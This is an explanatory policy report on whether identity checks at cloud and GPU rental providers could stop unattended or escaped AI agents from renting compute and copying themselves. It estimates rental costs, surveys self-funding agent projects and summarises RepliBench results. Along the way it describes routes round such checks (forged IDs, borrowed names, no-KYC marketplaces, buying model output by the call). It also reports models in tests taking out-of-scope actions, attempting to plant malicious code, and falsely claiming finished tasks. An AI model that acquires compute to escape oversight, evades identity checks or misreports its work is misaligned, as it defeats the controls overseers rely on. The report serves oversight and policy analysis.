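# Could identity checks on cloud and GPU rental stop AI agents from renting computers on their own?

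## What is an unattended agent, and what would an identity check on its landlord involve?

An AI agent is a program, built around an AI model, that carries out tasks by itself, such as browsing websites, writing and running code, sending messages and buying things. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) defines agents as AI systems that can plan and execute interactions in open-ended environments. It also distinguishes the model from an "agent instance", which is one running copy with its own user, memory and tools. A company that rents out computers deals with instances. Thousands of instances of one model may work for customers who check on them daily, while another instance works for nobody.

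A delegated agent acts through the account and with the money of a known person or company. An unattended agent keeps running with no person supervising it or answering for it, because its owner abandoned it, somebody released it on purpose, or it escaped. It still needs a computer, and most computers large enough to run it are in data centers whose owners rent them out. Banks have long had to establish who their customers are through know-your-customer (KYC) checks. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a similar duty for American cloud companies with foreign customers. Under such a rule, the tenant would have to pass an identity check run by the landlord.

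### What an agent needs in order to keep running

A running agent needs a model, a server and a way to pay for both. It can send requests over the internet to a model run by its developer, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, which bills for each request and can cut off the service. Or it can use an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Then no model company can cut the agent off, but the agent has to find a GPU, the kind of chip that most AI models run on. Either way, a server has to hold the program that keeps the agent running, along with the agent's memory and passwords.

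Money is the constraint that Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, put into a formula. An agent pays its own way when

$$\mathbb{E}[R] \geq C_{\text{op}}$$

E[R] is the revenue the agent can expect over a day or a week, and C_op is the total it spends over the same period on model calls, other tools and services, servers and storage, transaction fees, and failed attempts. An agent with a full wallet, or with a credit card that its owner has forgotten, can keep running at a loss until the money is gone.

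An agent that has money also needs a way to spend it. Banks open accounts for people and companies, and an agent is neither, so Qu and colleagues expect independent agents to rely on crypto wallets. Whoever holds a wallet's cryptographic key controls its funds, without having to give a name. A wallet can hold stablecoins, which are tokens meant to keep the value of a currency such as the dollar, and payment protocols such as x402 let software pay for web services with them.

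### Who rents out the machines

Compute is the processing power needed to train or run an AI model. Customers usually rent it by the hour through infrastructure as a service (IaaS), which lets them run their own software remotely on the provider's servers, storage and networks. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes an industry that has consolidated because large data centers are cheaper to run. The largest providers, known as hyperscalers, are chiefly Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. They sell everything from one small server to clusters of many thousands of chips. Smaller GPU clouds, such as CoreWeave and Lambda, concentrate on AI chips. Both kinds of company hold the customer's account and control the hardware.

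In a GPU marketplace such as Vast.ai, the company that signs up the tenant doesn't own the machine the tenant uses. It matches renters with many separate GPU owners. On a permissionless network such as Akash, shared software and a blockchain do the matching, and anyone with a crypto wallet can rent without a central company's approval. A rule that orders "the provider" to check identities is easy to apply to Amazon, but much harder to apply where nobody fills the provider's usual role.

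### Delegated, abandoned and escaped agents

A delegated agent acts on someone's behalf, so in principle there is always a person to ask about it. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) argues that a good arrangement would let outsiders verify that they are dealing with an AI agent, that it acts for a specific human, and that the human has permitted the action. In practice, agents often operate through their users' logins in ways that the service cannot see, according to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), which proposes an access token that names both the user and the agent. Without something like this, the landlord cannot tell whether a server is being rented by a person or by that person's agent.

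A delegated agent can become unattended without any change on the machine. The agent "stores the instruction, not the purpose", as *Who Can Say No?* (2026) puts it, and keeps running after the person who set it up has moved on. The paper cites a survey in which 82 per cent of organisations had found agents running that nobody had approved, while only a fifth had a set procedure for retiring agents. A vendor of control tools commissioned the survey, so the figures are rough at best. Still, neglect looks like a far more common origin of unattended agents than anything more dramatic.

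The extreme case of an unattended agent is one whose owner has died. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) is design fiction about blockchain-based agents that outlive their owners. The setting is invented, but the list of what an owner contributes is realistic: the owner funds the wallet, provides the compute, sets the objective and answers for the consequences. If the owner dies or loses the keys, the wallet keeps paying but the rest lapses, leaving "no operator to subpoena". *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) adds that such a system might function normally for a long time, until it or the world around it changes.

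An escaped agent has left its operator's control and must find its own landlord. Tests offer some evidence that models exceed their limits. Lagonsin (2026), in *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions*, reports that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found 19 out-of-scope actions in 122 runs across seven models. The institute had given the models internet access and switched off filters against cyber misuse, so the rate is weak evidence about ordinary use. The most serious incident was an attempt to insert malicious code into a real open-source project, which exceeded the model's limits but was not an escape.

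These renters differ in what identity they can show a provider. The abandoned agent already has an account that a real person opened, perhaps with a passport. An agent that somebody released on purpose has whatever identity its maker arranged, and an escaped one has none unless it steals or invents one.

### Where dependence on a named account ends

Qu and colleagues use the term "self-sovereign agent" for a persistent AI system that plans, decides and acts through digital interfaces without ongoing human participation. It has four properties: it operates without real-time oversight, obtains and spends resources to sustain itself, can move or copy itself between hosts, and can change its behaviour when conditions change. They describe four levels of progress towards such an agent.

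| Level | What the agent can do | What it depends on | What stops it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool-assisted | Use tools and work through long tasks | A sponsor's accounts, compute and payments | Ending the process or revoking its credentials |
| 2. Economically self-sustained | Hold money, spend it and cover its own costs | One host, or one account that required an identity | Shutting down the instance, whatever its balance |
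| 3. Replication-persistent | Rent new servers, transfer its keys and memory, resume work | A continuing supply of servers | Removing copies faster than new ones start |
| 4. Fully self-sovereign | Also revise its own tactics and code | The same supply, with more ways to reach it | The same, against an agent that adapts |

An unattended agent can rank low on this scale. For example, a forgotten Level 1 agent running on a company's cloud account is unattended, and it stops when the company stops paying.

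The weak point of Level 2 is the account in a person's name. At Level 3 any single host becomes disposable, and the agent's line survives as long as new copies start faster than others shut them down (λ_spawn > λ_takedown). Identity still matters there, because a new server comes from a provider, and a conventional cloud requires an account. If ten copies run on one verified account, they all end when the provider closes it. The agent escapes this dependence only when it can open new accounts under false or borrowed names, or can reach providers that ask for no name. Identity checks could therefore lower λ_spawn by slowing the start of new copies, and raise λ_takedown by helping investigators find existing ones. Qu and colleagues doubt that central control can do more than make such agents rarer, writing that it "affects prevalence, not existence". They also acknowledged, in April 2026, that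 no fully self-sovereign agent yet existed.

### How a bank checks a customer, and what each step could do about an agent

Know-your-customer (KYC) checks are most mature in banking, and *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) uses them as its model for AI compute. US federal regulations require each bank to have a written customer identification program (eCFR, *Title 31*).

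**Collecting data.** Before opening an account, the bank obtains a name, an address, an identification number such as a taxpayer or passport number and, for an individual, a date of birth. An agent has no true answers to give, so it has to make them up, steal them or find a person who will lend theirs. Compute providers already collect much of this information. Heim and colleagues drew on the privacy policies of six providers, large and small, and found names, phone numbers, identity documents, card details and IP addresses among the data collected, though they warned that customers can fake much of it.

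The bank then has to verify the customer's identity well enough to form "a reasonable belief that it knows the true identity" of the customer. It may inspect a photo ID or a company's articles of incorporation, or compare the customer's answers with a credit agency's files or a public database. If it cannot form that belief, its written procedures have to cover when to refuse, restrict or close the account, and this is the step at which a provider could turn an agent away.

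The strength of this barrier depends on whether AI agents can forge identity documents. AISI's *RepliBench*, a set of tests of whether models could copy themselves across the internet, included a task that required models to forge an ID card and a matching selfie to fool a simple KYC system. In the second quarter of 2025, models failed this task completely, although they handled cloud providers' websites and cryptocurrency payments well. AISI expected rapid improvement because better image generators had appeared after the tests. The result is also well over a year old, and basing a policy on it would be unwise.

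A bank may finish verifying a customer within a reasonable time after the account opens, and it can usually tolerate the delay. But an agent that rents servers by the hour could finish the job, or copy itself elsewhere, before anyone checks its identity documents. To prevent this, a cloud provider would have to verify the customer before the first server starts.

When a customer is a company, it may be a shell, so banks look for its beneficial owner, the natural person who ultimately owns or controls it. Under the rule summarised in *Information on Complying with the Customer Due Diligence (CDD) Final Rule*, from the US Treasury's financial crimes office (FinCEN), that means every individual who owns 25 percent or more of the company, plus an individual who controls it. The control test matters most here, because it should produce at least one human name even when ownership is scattered.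 Orrick's *FinCEN grants ‘exceptive relief’ from certain customer due diligence requirements* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that since February 2026 banks no longer have to identify the owners again for every new account. They do so when the company opens its first account, when facts cast doubt on what they know, and when their own risk procedures call for it. If an agent rented computers through a company, the same check would give the provider a person to contact. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) would put the question to the agent directly, with "Know Your Agent" checks that include which legal person ultimately stands behind it.

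**Monitoring.** The bank establishes what the account is for, watches for transactions that do not fit, and updates its information according to risk. Egan and Heim would have compute providers ask what the compute is for, look into subletting, and watch for use that departs from the stated purpose. This is the only step that could catch an agent whose owner walked away after sign-up, but it may miss one that does the same work every day and pays on time, because it looks like a good customer. OpenAI's *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* suggests a more direct remedy, in which those who deploy agents make them "time out" until a human reviews and reauthorizes them. A provider could similarly ask the account holder to check in from time to time.

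Banks keep a customer's identifying data for five years after the account closes, and their notes on how they verified it for five years after making them. For a compute provider, the equivalent would be a file linking a server used in a harmful act to a name, long after the server is gone.

**Reporting.** Banks check customers against government lists of suspected terrorists and report suspicious activity to the authorities. The lists are of little use against an agent, because it isn't on them. Reports of suspicious activity could help more if other providers received them before the agent tried to rent from them.

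### Prevention, attribution and shutdown

Egan and Heim raised the case of AI agents in a footnote. A worm-like model might seek compute to copy itself, so providers should ensure that only "legitimate legal entities" get access. The body of their proposal concerns customers who train the largest models, and an agent renting a single server would fall far below their threshold. The footnote also leaves open what the check should achieve. It could serve three aims, and a check that serves one well may do nothing for another.

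Prevention means keeping an unattended agent from ever getting a machine. It depends on collecting and verifying the customer's identity at sign-up, and it can work only against an agent that has no genuine name to give. It comes too late to stop an abandoned agent, because the owner has already passed the check honestly.

Attribution means that somebody can trace the machine to a person who launched the agent or should have been minding it. This is easy when an agent has been abandoned but hard when it uses a stolen identity. Chan and colleagues divide attribution into authenticating an identity and linking it to an agent or its actions. A KYC check authenticates the account holder, who may run many programs or have lost track of one. Chan and colleagues stress that the identity need not be public. A provider or another intermediary could hold it and release it only to authorised parties,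 because losing anonymity can endanger people and deter whistleblowers. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) cites Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Koh for two ways of making agents accountable: tie each one to a legally responsible human, or grant it legal personhood with assets that a court can reach. KYC on compute is a form of the first and has the same weakness when the human is dead, fictitious or out of reach.

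Shutdown means that the agent stops running. A provider can close an account without knowing who opened it, and Heim and colleagues rate that kind of enforcement as already highly feasible. But somebody first has to notice which account to close, and Heim and colleagues judge that providers cannot currently cut off a particular model without looking into the customer's code or data. A verified identity helps afterwards, by showing which other accounts the same customer holds and whom to ask for the passwords.

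So we have to ask two questions separately for each aim, kind of renter and kind of provider. The first is how much an identity check would add to what the provider can do without one, and the second is how much it would burden customers who are not agents.

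## How much compute does an unattended agent need, and what does it cost to rent?

Most of the bill depends on the size of the model. Its parameters, the numbers that training has set, normally all have to sit in the memory of the GPUs that run it. The memory an agent's model needs is therefore roughly

$$M \approx N \times \frac{b}{8} + W$$

in bytes, where N is the number of parameters, b is the number of bits that store each one, and W is working memory. Developers often start from 16 bits per parameter and can compress a model to 4, with some loss of quality. Working memory holds what the model retains of the text in front of it. In a conventional model it grows with the length of that text, which matters for an agent that carries a long record of its earlier steps.

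A model with one trillion parameters stored at 4 bits each takes 500 GB of memory. A server with eight H100s, Nvidia chips with 80 GB of memory each, has 640 GB, which leaves 140 GB for working memory. Sarı, in *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, puts the median advertised price of an H100 at $3.92 an hour in November 2026, so eight of them cost about $22,900 for a month of 730 hours. Tenants often pay less than the advertised price. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports transactions at $2.74 an hour in mid-October, compared with an advertised median of $3.53 in the same week. At $2.74, eight H100s cost about $16,000 a month.

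### Renting enough GPUs for a leading open-weight model

Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is one of the strongest open-weight models of late 2026. Its download page, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, which should take 1.4 TB at 4 bits each. The actual files are probably a little larger, since Moonshot AI made K3.1 Pro by further training its July model, Kimi K3, which takes up 1.56 TB (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*).

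The model uses only a small part of its parameters for each token, which is a word or piece of a word. Each layer of K3 that works this way contains 896 blocks of parameters, called "experts", and selects 16 of them per token. In K3.1 Pro, about 104 billion parameters are active at once, according to 问舟 (2026), *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. Using only some of the parameters makes the model faster but saves no memory, because the next token may need different experts.

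vLLM is a widely used program for running models. Its developers' *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) reports that K3 barely fits on one server with eight B300s, which are among Nvidia's newest chips. At Sarı's median of $9.32 an hour per chip, that server costs about $54,400 a month, or about $29,300 at the median of $5.02 for tenants who commit to a longer term. K3 needs at least sixteen of the slightly older B200s, which raises the cost to about $93,300 a month.

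Hyperstack, a GPU cloud, showed in July that K3 also runs on older chips. It used 32 H100s at $64 an hour, or about $46,700 a month. The model was answering requests eleven minutes after the software started, so a provider that took a few days to verify a new customer, as a bank may, would finish much too late to stop the model from running.

An agent renting on this scale would stand out. Only 10 per cent of the B300 listings in Sarı's catalogue had confirmed availability in early November, against 57 per cent for the RTX 4090, a consumer card. The true shares may be higher, because some listings don't give their stock. Prices could rise or fall. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus at the end of November, while EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026) reports that GPU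 rents rose that month. Even at half the present price, the agent would need more than $25,000 a month.

Prices also differ widely between providers. For the H200, a chip between the H100 and the B200, Sarı found offers from $2.09 an hour at Beam, a small provider, to $13.78 at Microsoft Azure. The servers are not identical, but an agent trying to save money would have reason to avoid the hyperscalers even if they didn't ask for identification.

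### A small model on one consumer card

A model with 30 billion parameters takes up 15 GB of memory at 4 bits per parameter. It fits on a single RTX 4090, which has 24 GB and rents for a median of $0.48 an hour, or about $350 a month. Many providers also rent out interruptible capacity, which they can take back at short notice. The typical discount for chips of this generation is 46 per cent, which would reduce the monthly cost to about $190. Interruptible capacity suits an agent that regularly saves its progress and can resume on another machine.

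A middle option is OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b. Its roughly 120 billion parameters take up about 60 GB at 4 bits, so it fits on one 80 GB A100, a chip Nvidia announced in 2020. At Sarı's median of $1.94 an hour, renting one for a month costs about $1,400. *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference*, by Ornn, a company that sells data on compute prices, calculates that the A100 produces this model's output more cheaply than the newer H100 at September 2026 spot rents. The comparison draws on different test set-ups, so the exact gap is uncertain. Still, a rule that covered only the newest chips would miss hardware that is good enough for an agent and sometimes cheaper to use.

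The small models that an agent could run have improved quickly. Puri (2026), in *Small models, big threats*, collected the scores of more than 5,000 open models on six benchmarks and traced how large a model had to be to reach a given average. The size needed to average 35 per cent fell about tenfold in a year. The best model in the data scored only 52 per cent, and the newest Meta Llama models included date from 2024, so the small models of late 2026 are probably a good deal better.

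Puri, a researcher at the US think tank RAND, then estimated how much compute it would take to repeat real harmful campaigns using models with under 30 billion parameters. The campaigns included automated disinformation around the Brexit vote and an email scam that cost companies millions of dollars. For each campaign, Puri counted the texts, images and voice recordings the attacker would have to generate, measured the compute needed to generate them on a V100, an older Nvidia data-center chip, and ran simulations to account for uncertainty. Ten V100s, which cost a few thousand dollars in total second-hand, provided more compute than the upper estimate for any campaign. Common business and academic uses, such as transcribing customer calls, needed more compute than the campaigns, so a threshold low enough to catch the campaigns would also catch those users.

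These results concern the quantity of compute, and Puri assumed the models' output would be good enough. Puri concedes that this is not fully proven, but cites an experiment in which models with as few as 7 billion parameters were more politically persuasive than a human control group. An unattended agent must also plan, pay its bills and recover from its own mistakes for weeks, and Puri's simulations did not test whether a small model can do that.

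### Buying model output by the call

An agent can also avoid renting a GPU by paying a company per token to run the model. It then needs only an ordinary server, which costs roughly $10 to $25 a month. Kimi's K3.1 Pro costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, according to *Kimi最大迷思是，它什么都想要，但卡是有限的* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site 虎嗅网. A million input tokens and a million output tokens together cost 75 cents on the lighter "Flash" models from its competitors DeepSeek and MiniMax, a sixteenth of Kimi's $12, although DeepSeek charges double at peak times.

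Suppose a busy agent reads 10 million tokens a day and writes one million. With K3.1 Pro, it would pay $30 a day, or about $910 a month. With a Flash model at the 75-cent rate, it would pay less than $7.50 a day, or under $230 a month.

| Arrangement | GPU memory for the parameters | Cost per month |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro on eight rented B300s | about 1,560 GB | $54,400 |
| One trillion parameters on eight rented H100s | 500 GB | $22,900 |
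| 120 billion parameters on one rented A100 | 60 GB | $1,400 |
| 30 billion parameters on one rented RTX 4090 | 15 GB | $350 |
| Ordinary server, K3.1 Pro by the call | none | about $930 |
| Ordinary server, Flash model by the call | none | under $260 |

Buying by the call is so much cheaper because the seller spreads its GPUs over many customers. A single agent could hardly keep a large server busy. The top speed vLLM measured for one user of K3 was 370 tokens a second, on sixteen chips. An agent writing nonstop at that speed would produce about 970 million tokens a month. If it also read ten tokens for each one it wrote, the bill at Moonshot AI's prices would be about $29,000, little more than half the cost of renting the eight B300s. Real agents spend much of their time waiting for web pages and replies, and a rented GPU costs the same when it is idle.

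The advantage may be growing. EconoTimes reports that the average price of model tokens fell by 39 per cent from October to November. That average is weighted by use, so part of the drop may come from customers switching to cheaper models.

This would leave a large gap in a rule that required identity checks only for GPU rental. The GPU provider would check the company that sells the model's output, and that company would pass because its documents are genuine. The agent would be that company's customer, so the GPU provider would never check it. To reach the agent, the rule would have to cover ordinary servers, which people also rent to host small websites, or the sale of model output. A rule that applied only to large amounts of compute, as the export-control threshold does, would also miss the agent with one RTX 4090.

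The agent gives up some independence when it buys by the call. The seller receives every request, can look for signs that nobody is in charge, and can close the account. Only the developer of a closed model and its authorised partners can sell access to it, so few companies would have to cooperate to shut the agent out. If the model is open-weight, the agent can switch to another seller. In September 2026 Ornn counted 18 to 22 sellers for each of several popular open models on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many model sellers. Depending on the model, the most expensive seller charged between 1.8 and 5.6 times as much as the cheapest. Quality and reliability also varied, so switching might mean paying more or getting worse service. The agent might not need a bank account, because Qu and colleagues name OpenRouter among the services that accept cryptocurrency.

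### Can an agent earn its rent?

An agent with no sponsor has to cover these costs itself once its savings run out. Under Qu and colleagues' break-even condition, its expected revenue must cover running the model, outside tools, servers, transaction fees and waste from failed attempts. Running the model is the largest cost in most of the arrangements above, and waste is the hardest to predict. 虎嗅网 mentions users of K3.1 Pro who hit their usage limit after a single 3D-modelling task. An agent that paid by the token could lose a week's profit on such a task.

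An agent's costs are easy to estimate, but there is little evidence about how much it could earn. Qu and colleagues cite a 2025 report of an agent that wrote and published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, or roughly ten cents a post. At that rate it would earn about $870 a month, enough to rent the RTX 4090 or to pay for a Flash model by the call. That would be slightly too little to pay for K3.1 Pro by the call, and would rent the eight B300s for about twelve hours. But this is one person's account of a single week, and the money came through a publishing platform that could have ended the arrangement at any time. If thousands of agents did the same, the income from each post would presumably fall.

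Skilled work pays better, but in 2025 agents were bad at it. The Remote Labor Index tests agents on projects drawn from real freelance work, such as architectural design and game development, and the agent Manus completed 2.5 per cent of them to a professional standard. At that rate, each job a client accepts has to pay for forty attempts. If an attempt costs a dollar's worth of tokens, a $40 job would cover them. But an agent that disappointed 39 clients out of 40 would probably lose the account it used to find work.

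The 2.5 per cent is only a starting point, because models have improved a great deal since. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports a score of 65.7 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of realistic coding tasks, close to the 66.4 per cent of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. But 问舟 reports that K3.1 Pro came first among open-weight models and only thirteenth overall in a ranking by the testing company Arena. That ranking draws on more than 17,500 real sessions in which people used the model as an agent. Neither test measures whether anyone would pay for the work or whether the pay would exceed the cost of the tokens. Qu and colleagues complained in April that no comprehensive benchmark measured revenue and cost together. They also pointed out that agents build on their own earlier output, so a small mistake early in a long job can spoil everything after it, a weakness that short tests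 tend to hide.

On these figures, an agent that bought cheap model output or rented one consumer GPU would need to earn about $10 a day. That looks attainable for a capable agent, although a single week of blogging is weak evidence for it. An agent that ran K3.1 Pro on servers it rented itself would need about $1,800 a day, far more than any earnings in the evidence.

How long an agent with savings can run at a loss depends on what it rents. With $10,000, it could rent the eight B300s for less than six days or an RTX 4090 for more than two years.

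If an agent makes a profit, it can pay for copies of itself, and at these prices each copy on a consumer card costs another $350 a month. Qu and colleagues describe three ways to divide the money. Each copy could keep its own wallet and all its earnings, all copies could share one wallet with the developer, or each could pay the developer part of its surplus as a kind of tax. They expect the two arrangements that pay the developer to appear first, because developers need a reason to build such agents. In those cases, investigators could try to trace the payments to the developer even if the server's account were under a false name.

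## Have agents rented compute on their own so far?

Computer programs, including some AI agents, have rented servers without a person approving each purchase. But people started all of these programs, and every documented rental went through a company or person that investigators could identify. There is no public evidence that an escaped agent has rented a machine.

The idea of software renting its own servers is older than today's AI models. Bitcoin Wiki's *Agent* traces it to a 2011 forum post about programs that would sell services for Bitcoin and rent servers with the proceeds. A 2016 thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Autonomous Self-replicating Code*, describes prototypes of a program that would sell file-sharing capacity, buy a new server with the Bitcoin it earned and install itself there. Tribler's *Dollynator*, from the same file-sharing project, added a form of machine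 learning to this cycle. Ordinary software can evidently buy a server. Language models might also be able to find paid work and adapt when a provider changes its website or terms.

### Hyperbolic's agent kit

Hyperbolic runs a GPU marketplace and offers an agent kit that connects a language model to it. According to Hyperbolic, the agent works out how much GPU memory a job needs, lists the available machines and chooses the most cost-effective one. It then buys credits with stablecoins, rents the machine and logs in to it remotely, all "without human intervention".

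Somebody still has to install the kit and put money in the wallet. That person can stop the program or empty the wallet, and Hyperbolic could presumably refuse to sell the agent more credits. Such an agent starts out as delegated and becomes unattended only if its owner stops monitoring it.

Hyperbolic gives no figures for how many agents have rented GPUs this way or what any of them earned. Its announcement also overstates what agents can do in at least one case. It says agents can now validate transactions on the Ethereum blockchain, but it offers $2,000 to whoever builds the feature that would let an agent run a validator. The rental steps are easier to believe, because Hyperbolic published the code and models were already good at similar tasks in tests. But the rental steps show only that an agent can rent a GPU from a company that wants agents as customers and has built an interface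 for them.

### Truth Terminal and Spore.fun

Two earlier experiments gave agents their own money. One was Truth Terminal, which the researcher Andy Ayrey created as performance art and which posted on the social network X. *Spore in the Wild* (Hu and Rong, 2025) reports that Truth Terminal persuaded the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen to send it $50,000 in Bitcoin, but mentions no server that the agent rented for itself.

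In December 2024, Marvin Tong and the team behind Phala Network, which sells compute in exchange for cryptocurrency, launched Spore.fun, an experiment in which AI agents paid for their own compute. Each agent issued its own crypto token, promoted it on X and paid Phala with the money the token raised. An agent could create offspring if its token reached a total value of $500,000, but had to shut itself down if the token missed that target within a set period, such as 14 days.

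Hu and Rong followed the experiment from January to April 2025. They collected 17,214 posts by the original agent, traced the agents' transactions and interviewed two of the developers. The original agent's offspring included two agents in the second generation, six in the third, four in the fourth and one in the fifth. By May 2025 only the original agent was still running. Its wallet held about $114,000, enough to rent eight B300s for about two months at November 2026 prices.

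This is the best-documented case of AI agents paying for their own compute. But the money came from people speculating on tokens in an overheated market, so the case is poor evidence that an agent can earn enough from work to pay for its compute.

People also had several ways to stop the agents. The agents ran in trusted execution environments, protected areas of a chip that keep even the machine's owner from reading or altering what runs inside, but the developers kept a "kill switch". The developers also intervened to keep the experiment going, rewriting the launch procedure after trading bots had bought up new tokens ahead of ordinary buyers. X could have suspended the accounts through which the agents attracted buyers. Phala, whose own team had built the agents, also rented them the computers they ran on.

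### Conway's Automaton and its founder's servers

The Automaton, which Sigil Wen released in February 2026, is an open-source agent that must cover its own costs or stop running. According to Conway Research's project description, *Automaton*, the program creates a crypto wallet when first run and asks the user for a name, a first instruction and the user's own wallet address. It then uses its wallet to sign in to a service called Conway Cloud and gets a key that lets it buy virtual machines and model output with stablecoins.

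The agent switches to a cheaper model and drops nonessential tasks as its balance falls, and it stops when the balance reaches zero. An agent that does well can rent another virtual machine, put money in a new wallet and start a copy of itself on that machine.

Nobody has to give a name to use Conway Research's service, which promises "No human account setup required". *Autonomy vs. Guardrails*, an article from the crypto news outlet Bankless, describes the service as having no account and no KYC. But the agent has a key and a credit balance with Conway, and Conway can presumably cancel both to shut the agent down, much as it could by closing an account.

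The person behind Conway Cloud is easy to identify. In a note on the project's page, Wen reported having bought more physical servers for it. TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026) summarises an interview in which Wen described loading server credits $1,000 at a time, watching the agents use them up within minutes, and maxing out personal credit cards to keep up. Whoever sold those credits presumably had Wen's name and card number. Conway Cloud also offered closed models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, so somebody probably also held a named account with an authorised seller of those models.

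An authority that wanted to stop the automatons could therefore start with Wen, who could turn off the servers. An automaton gains little protection by copying itself within Conway Cloud, because Wen could turn off the copies' servers too.

It's also unclear how far the agents supported themselves. The software includes a command that lets the creator add funds, so some automatons may have run on their creators' money. It also isn't clear how much of Wen's spending the agents' payments covered.

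There still seems to be no independent count of how many automatons survived. Wen said that thousands of them were contacting GitHub, the site that hosts the code, to look for updates, but a program can do that without ever having earned anything, and the figure doesn't show how long any of them lasted. Wen was vague about which strategies made money, arguing that successful agents would keep their methods secret, as human traders do. Bankless noted that nobody had yet verified whether Conway Cloud worked at any meaningful scale.

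Blockchain records could supply part of the answer, because automatons register on a blockchain called Base under ERC-8004, a standard for agent identities. OB-David analysed ERC-8004 records from January to June 2026 in *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, but these came from Ethereum's main blockchain, where the automatons do not register. A similar study of Base would also be limited, because such records show what an agent's wallet did but not whether a person or a program initiated it, as *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (2026) points out. That paper selected ten crypto investment projects and found that the vast majority of their "agents" did not trade autonomously. One project, TrueNorth, suggests trades and waits for the user's approval.

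*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, describes the belief that a wallet makes an agent autonomous as a common misconception. A wallet lets software pay without asking anyone, but an administrator can still shut down the server the software runs on. Wen defends the project by arguing that building such agents in the open is safer because the community can watch how they develop. That argument would be stronger if Conway published how long its agents last and what they earn.

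### Survival figures from a simulation

Detailed survival figures do exist for a simpler kind of program, one with no language model. *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (Dogariu and Pouwelse, 2026) describes software that shares openly licensed videos and rents its own servers. Every twelve hours, fixed rules determine whether each server extends its lease, starts a copy or, if its lease is about to end, sends its remaining Bitcoin to another server. The software rents from SporeStack, a marketplace that takes cryptocurrency and does not require an email address, but the tests used a stand-in for SporeStack and a private version of the Bitcoin network.

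In the first test, one server started with €10,000 and no income. Within 25 simulated days it had grown into a fleet of 33. The first server expired on day 49 and the last on day 153. A server cost €98 for 30 days, so €10,000 bought about 3,060 days of server time, enough to run a single server that never copied itself for more than eight years. Copying protects an agent against the loss of any one machine, but it uses up savings much faster.

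In the second test, the fleet received income and kept between about 40 and 80 servers running for most of 510 simulated days. It started 268 servers and lost 190. The researchers had set the income at ten times the rent, partly because about half the payments failed to arrive, so the test doesn't show that real users would pay enough. They calculate that storage on such a fleet would cost roughly ten times the commercial rate. Its most likely customers would be people whose material other hosts might take down.

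The second test also shows how a fleet might change over time. Each server had a caution setting, and a higher setting meant it had to have more money left after paying for a copy. Copies inherited their parent's setting with a small random change. While income flowed, servers with lower settings made copies about 50 per cent faster. They did not die more often when income stopped, probably because the pauses were short. If the same happened among real agents, those that copied themselves most readily would become more common when money was easy to earn.

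Even this fleet could have been stopped by anyone who controlled a single code repository, because every server checked it once a minute and ran whatever update it found. Dogariu and Pouwelse plan to have users vote on updates instead. The fleet also depended on a single marketplace for its servers.

| Project | Who launched it | Where the money came from | What it rented | Earnings on record | Who could stop it |
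|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic's agent kit | Any user | The user | GPUs through Hyperbolic | None published | The user; presumably Hyperbolic |
| Truth Terminal | Andy Ayrey | Marc Andreessen and others | No rental on record | $50,000 in Bitcoin | Presumably Ayrey |
| Spore.fun | Phala's team, then the agents themselves | Token buyers | Compute from Phala | $114,000 in the survivor's wallet | The developers |
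| Automaton | Any user, then the agents themselves | The user, Wen and any earnings | Virtual machines from Conway Cloud | No verified figures | Wen |
| Delft video servers | The researchers | Simulated funds | Simulated servers | Simulated only | Whoever controlled the code |

Hyperbolic, Phala and Conway all set out to attract agents as customers, so their experience is weak evidence of how an agent would fare with a provider that wanted to keep it out.

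### Scores on obtaining compute and passing identity checks

Controlled tests come closer to that situation. In April 2025, the UK AI Security Institute published RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks in 20 groups. The institute divided self-replication into four abilities: obtaining a model's parameters, obtaining money or compute, copying the agent onto new machines, and keeping access to them. The tasks ran in a closed environment, with simulated versions of outside services where possible. In one task, the model had to open an Amazon Web Services account, which included simulated email and text-message verification.

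The best model had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 task groups, and on nine of them when the tasks were in their hardest versions. Allowing ten attempts is reasonable for renting, since an agent that fails to open an account can often try again, but it is too generous for stealing a model's parameters, where one failed attempt may alert the owner.

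Models were consistently good at obtaining compute, and they had some success at persuading simulated people to give them money. But every model failed the identity check. AISI concluded that models would face significant barriers in the traditional financial system unless people helped them.

The scores may understate what the models could do. Some models took no action but claimed to have finished a task, and others noticed they were in a simulation and refused to continue.

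AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives newer results for 11 of the 20 groups. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, while two models from summer 2025 succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time. The top five models again did best at obtaining compute and money, and had more trouble copying themselves onto machines and keeping access. AISI did not give a separate score for the identity check, so the figures don't show whether models had become better at passing it.

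These tests measured each step separately and in simplified form, whereas a real agent would have to complete them in sequence without anyone noticing. An agent with a 60 per cent chance of completing each of four independent steps would complete all four about 13 per cent of the time. Retries would raise its chances, but any failure that someone noticed would lower them.

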